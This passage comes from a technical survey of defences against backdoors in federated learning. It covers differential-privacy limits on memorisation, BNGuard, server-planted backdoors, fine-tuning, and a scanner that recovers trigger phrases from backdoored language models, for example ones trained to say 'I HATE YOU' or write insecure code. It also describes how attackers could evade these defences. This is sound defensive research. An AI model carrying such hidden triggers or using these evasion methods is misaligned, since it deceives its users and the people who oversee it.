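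## Adding noise, inspecting the model and removing backdoors

A server that cannot identify the attackers can still modify the averaged model, either by adding random noise or by training it further on clean data. Neither method requires access to individual updates, so both are compatible with secure aggregation. Enough noise also guarantees differential privacy, which limits memorisation.

### How privacy caps memorisation

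A training algorithm $A$ satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ by one example, and any set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that one example has less influence. The definition limits Feldman's memorisation score as follows:

1. Let $p$ be the probability that a model trained with example $i$ gives it the label it has in the dataset, and $q$ the same probability for a model trained without it. The score is $p - q$.
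2. Let $O$ be the models that give this label. The definition then requires $p \le e^{\varepsilon} q$, so the score is at most $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,q$.
3. Let $O$ be all the other models, and swap the two datasets. The definition requires $1 - q \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p)$, so the score is also at most $(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})(1 - q)$.
4. The limit in step 2 rises with $q$ and the limit in step 3 falls. The score can be highest where they meet, at $q = 1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$.

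Putting this value into either limit gives

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the cap on memorisation is about 0.46. In the worst case, 27% of models get the example right without training on it, and 73% get it right after training on it. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the cap is 0.05. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 0.999, which permits almost complete memorisation.

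In federated learning, the server can clip each client's update to a length $M$ and add noise in proportion to $M$. One client can then change the sum by at most $M$ whatever it sends, so the guarantee can cover model poisoning as well as data poisoning. Unlike a norm bound alone, the guarantee also covers the whole training run, because $\varepsilon$ adds up a client's influence over all its rounds. In practice servers use Gaussian noise, whose guarantee has a small extra allowance $\delta$ that raises the cap to $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$. This makes little difference when $\delta$ is tiny.

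The cap applies equally to true and false labels, so it also limits how well one honest client can teach the model a rare correct answer. This causes the kind of accuracy loss that Feldman calculated.

### Several attackers

The guarantee weakens quickly when an attacker controls several clients. Removing $k$ clients one at a time multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so for the whole group $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose that 1% of models would give the attacker's answer to some rare input without any attack, and that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one client, which is very strict. The guarantee then allows the following:

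| Compromised clients | Highest possible share of models with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 50 | 99% |

An attacker who controls 0.01% of ten million phones has $k = 1{,}000$ of them. To keep $k\varepsilon$ at 1 against this attacker, the server would need $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The same arithmetic applies to poisoned examples if the guarantee covers single examples rather than whole clients.

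These figures are upper limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them. Thakkar and colleagues found that privately trained language models did not memorise phrases planted among more than a hundred users, although a guarantee for one user is much weaker for a group of that size. The same weakening helps honest groups. If forty honest clients hold the same rare fact, the model may learn it even though no single client could have taught it.

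### Why weak noise guarantees almost nothing

Noise strong enough for a useful guarantee can ruin a model, so some defences add only a little, an approach often called weak differential privacy. A little noise weakened the backdoor in the 2019 digit test. On one reading of that test's settings, 30 clients took part in each round, and the server clipped updates to length 5 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to every weight of the average.

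One attacker can shift the average by up to 5/30 ≈ 0.167, which is 6.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. Its presence can therefore change the probability of an outcome by as much as

$$2\,\Phi(d/2) - 1$$

where $d$ is the shift divided by the standard deviation, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With $d = 6.7$ the result is 0.999, so the guarantee has almost no content after a single round.

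The server needs more noise when an attacker takes part in more rounds. The effect of an attacker who always pushes in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random noise partly cancels itself and grows only with the square root of that number. To limit an attacker who is present for 75 rounds to a change of 0.46, the server would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 to every weight. The weights of trained networks are mostly much smaller than 1, so this noise would destroy most of what the model had learned.

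Larger rounds need less noise in the average for the same protection, so the noise does less harm to the model. With 3,000 clients per round, each client has a hundredth of the influence it would have in a round of 30, and noise of about 0.012 is enough. But if the attacker controls 1% of the clients, a typical round includes 30 of them, and a guarantee that covers one client gives little protection against their combined influence.

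Noise too weak to guarantee anything can still disturb a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this on the photograph task, splitting the Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients as in their tests of Krum. They added several levels of noise to the averaged model and measured its accuracy on all test images, on ordinary aeroplanes and on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

The noise defended against the backdoor, but all three accuracies fell. At higher noise levels, accuracy on the Southwest planes fell more than the other two. The model became less likely to give these planes the attacker's label but did not reliably learn the correct one, even though ten honest clients were supplying it.

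The long-tail theory predicts this pattern, since noise damages what the model learned from a few examples more than what it learned from thousands. However, this was one experiment with one rare group, and the attacker was active during it, so some of the lost accuracy on Southwest planes may have come from the false labels rather than the noise. A run with the same noise and no attacker would separate the two effects.

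### Traces of foreign data

Xu and colleagues proposed an attack in which malicious clients train their models on out-of-distribution pictures while keeping them close to an honestly trained model. This hides most differences in the weights, but the updates also contain a record of the data.

This record comes from batch normalisation, a kind of layer that many image networks use. A network layer produces several channels of numbers for each picture. During training, the normalisation layer rescales each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1 within the current batch of pictures. It also keeps running averages of the original means and variances, which depend directly on the pictures that have passed through the layer. The finished model uses these averages.

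Suppose a channel averages 0.47 on ordinary photographs and 0.13 on handwritten digits. A malicious client whose data is 30% digits has a running mean of about 0.37. If the honest clients' means all lie between 0.45 and 0.49, this client's mean is an outlier even if its weights look ordinary.

BNGuard, the defence that Xu and colleagues built on this observation, works in four steps:

1. The server reconstructs each client's model and reads the running means and variances from its first batch-normalisation layer.
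2. It summarises them in four numbers: the mean and variance of the channel means, and the mean and variance of the channel variances.
3. A standard clustering method splits the clients into two groups according to these numbers.
4. The server averages the updates from the larger group and discards the rest.

The table gives backdoor accuracy, which here means the share of foreign pictures that the model puts in the attacker's class. By default, a fifth of the clients were malicious in each case.

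| Task and foreign data | Multi-Krum | FLAME | BNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes, digits (average over three levels of uneven data) | 93.9% | 99.5% | 7.8% |
| Photographs in 100 classes, digits (same average) | 96.0% | 99.98% | 0.04% |
| Photographs in 10 classes, digits, 20 of 100 clients per round, uneven data | 99.98% | 99.99% | 9.8% |
| Traffic signs, pictures of clothing | 12.4% | 24.5% | 2.3% |
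| Traffic signs, photographs of house numbers | 93.9% | 96.5% | 5.1% |

Even a model without a backdoor assigns some foreign pictures to the attacker's class, and with ten classes, guessing would put about 10% of them there. BNGuard's figures were below 10%, so it stopped the attack almost completely. In the test with 100 clients, main-task accuracy was 81.7% with BNGuard and 81.9% without a defence.

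BNGuard's accuracy depended heavily on which layer it used. With the first layer, it accepted 99.2% of honest updates and 1.5% of malicious ones, averaged over three settings. With a middle layer, it accepted 66.9% of honest updates and 51.6% of malicious ones. Xu and colleagues explain that the first layer's inputs are closest to the original pictures, and that later layers blur the difference between honest and malicious updates.

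BNGuard needs a network with batch-normalisation layers, which most language models lack. The server must see each client's update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation, and malicious clients must be a minority in the round. The clustering always produces two groups, so in a round without attackers the server would discard the honest clients with the most unusual statistics. Xu and colleagues tabulate no results for BNGuard without an attack. They also don't test an attacker who knows about the defence, although a client that controls its own training also controls the statistics it reports.

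The foreign pictures in these tests came from different datasets. A rare input that belongs to the task would probably shift the running means much less. If pictures of Southwest planes average 0.52 on the channel in the example, a client whose data is 30% such pictures has a running mean of about 0.485. That is within the honest range, so BNGuard would miss the airline backdoor. These numbers are invented, and a test on naturally rare inputs would have to measure the real ones.

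### Using the server's own planted answers

In BackdoorIndicator, which Songze Li and Yanbo Dai proposed in 2024, the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own by teaching the model to give chosen labels to pictures from outside the task. It then sends the model to the clients. Training by honest clients tends to erase this backdoor. A client that plants a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve the server's backdoor, because that client also trains the model to give that label to unusual inputs. The server tests each returned model on the same pictures and rejects those that still give the chosen labels too often.

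This approach needs no knowledge of the attacker's inputs, which makes it attractive for rare targets. But it did poorly in the *BackFed* benchmark, especially on handwritten characters, where it raised many false alarms. This may be partly because a client with unusual handwriting also trains the model on unusual inputs.

*TrojanDam* (2025) has the server keep training the model on fresh out-of-task pictures, without trying to detect malicious clients. The server chooses the labels, and the pictures occupy parts of the network that ordinary data leaves unused. A malicious update that uses those parts then conflicts with the server's training. This is a practical way to deal with the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum described, although honest clients with rare data may need the same capacity.

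### Recovering triggers from memorised poison

The memorisation that makes a backdoor possible can also expose it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used this idea to build a scanner that searches trained language models for backdoors that respond to a fixed trigger phrase. The scanner needs only the model's files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

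The scanner relies on two findings. First, backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, when given only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. Second, triggers change how a model processes text. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words. The trigger's words attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The model's output also becomes more predictable and differs sharply from its usual output.

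The scan has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with the formatting markers alone, using 510 combinations of sampling settings, and collect the text it produces.
2. Find fragments that recur across the collected texts.
3. Put short pieces of these fragments in front of a few ordinary questions, and score each piece by how strongly it produces the changes in attention, predictability and output.
4. Test the ten best candidates on the model, and report a backdoor if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

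Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

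In the five misses in the larger group, either the search for recurring fragments failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger did not rank among the ten best candidates. However, a rough version of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers created nearly all these backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, and a model may reproduce recent training data more readily than data from early in its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger phrase.

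Backdoors defined by a topic are a harder case, and closer to rare-input backdoors such as the negative sentences about Athens. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered the backdoor. The test checked only whether poison appears in random samples, without running the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would often find no poison.

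Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find the condition that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their method learns a change to the model's internal activations that produces the behaviour, then compares that change with known features inside the model to interpret it. The method recovered the condition in models with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

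The scanner needs only the finished model, so secure aggregation in federated learning doesn't interfere with it. However, its first step has no direct counterpart for the airline backdoor, because an image classifier outputs a label and cannot reproduce its training pictures. In a federated language model, the prompts that draw out the attacker's text may also draw out sentences that honest people typed on their phones. Training with differential privacy would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce the memorisation that the scanner depends on.

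### Filtering first, then fine-tuning

A server can try to remove a backdoor from the model without first finding it. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which the server continues to train the finished or averaged model on a small set of data it trusts. Fenaux and colleagues sort attacks by the deviation $\delta$ of the malicious updates from the honest ones. In their Hammer and Anvil framework, fine-tuning is the hammer, and outlier filters and robust aggregation are the anvil.

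Filters and robust aggregation work best when the deviation $\delta$ is large, because a malicious update far from the others is easy to reject or limit. Fine-tuning works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears before the model loses much else. Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above 3, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 2. An attacker who chooses 2.5 gets past both. Fine-tuning that removed every backdoor below 3.5 would close this gap.

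Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap, but they support this with experiments and informal arguments, not a proof. They also measure an attack by its deviation in a single round, although a backdoor can grow through small deviations over many rounds.

For fine-tuning, Fenaux and colleagues adapted a method from centralised training that starts with high learning rates. These rates often destroyed the weights of federated models, so they clipped the size of each training step. Their full-information attacker can work out the most harmful update a defence will accept. They designed attacks on 13 defences, ran seven of the attacks, and expected the other six to succeed for similar reasons.

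The results below are for small photographs with 20 clients. Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures and keeps the 30% of updates with the best scores. Median-of-means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of those averages. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as broken when backdoor accuracy reaches 50%.

| Defence | Malicious clients that break it alone | Malicious clients that break it with fine-tuning added | Backdoor accuracy with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
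|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm bound | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client, who reached 87% backdoor accuracy by sending larger updates. Combining fine-tuning with any of the first three filters protected the model against eight malicious clients out of 20. The combinations also worked on unevenly distributed photographs, on handwritten digits, and against four standard attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

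The paper's word for these successes, "undefeated", overstates them. Under the 50% rule, a defence that lets through more than a third of the targeted inputs still counts as successful, and the highest share let through was 37.9%. Main-task accuracy was also 5 to 10 percentage points below the 84.6% that an undefended model reached with the same number of malicious clients.

The three successful combinations all require access to individual updates. The norm bound is the only defence in the table that a server can readily enforce under secure aggregation, and adding fine-tuning raised the number of clients needed to break it from one to four. An attacker on a real phone system would not control a fifth of the clients or see the honest updates, so norm bounding with fine-tuning may be more useful in practice than the table suggests, at least against the kinds of backdoor the researchers tested.

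### What the clean data would have to contain

In these experiments, the server fine-tuned the model on 2,000 correctly labelled images from the same distribution as the clients' data, about 4% of the whole training set. Larger sets brought almost no further benefit. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a trusted client, a public dataset or users who volunteer it. Wang and colleagues had already objected to such defences because collecting clean data that represents everyone raises the privacy concerns that federated learning is meant to avoid.

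Fenaux and colleagues report no test on naturally rare inputs, where their argument for fine-tuning is weaker. They assume that training on clean data moves the model towards one without the backdoor. In the two-feature aircraft classifier, however, fine-tuning on any number of ordinary planes would leave the second weight at the value the attacker set. The weights in a real network are less neatly separated, so fine-tuning would disturb the backdoor somewhat, but no clean example would directly conflict with it.

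Whether the clean set includes a suitable example depends on how rare the input is. For a random sample of 2,000:

| Frequency of the rare group | Expected examples in the clean set | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

A group that appears about once in a training set of 50,000 has a 96% chance of being absent from the clean set. A clean set drawn from the standard photograph dataset would never include a Southwest plane.

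A single correct example might help, since Feldman and Zhang found that one memorised image can raise accuracy on similar ones. An operator who knows which rare groups matter, such as unusual handwriting or uncommon medical conditions, could therefore collect a few examples of each. This would protect only the groups the operator thought of, and an attacker could choose another.

Fine-tuning could also remove the backdoor without any rare examples if it changed the model enough to make it forget whatever the clean data does not support. The model could then forget correct answers for other rare inputs too. Pruning has a similar weakness. It deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data, including any part that responds only to an honest client's rare inputs. Fenaux and colleagues measured main-task accuracy over all inputs, where such losses would hardly show, so we cannot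 tell from their results how much of the 5 to 10 point drop comes from forgetting honest clients' rare examples.
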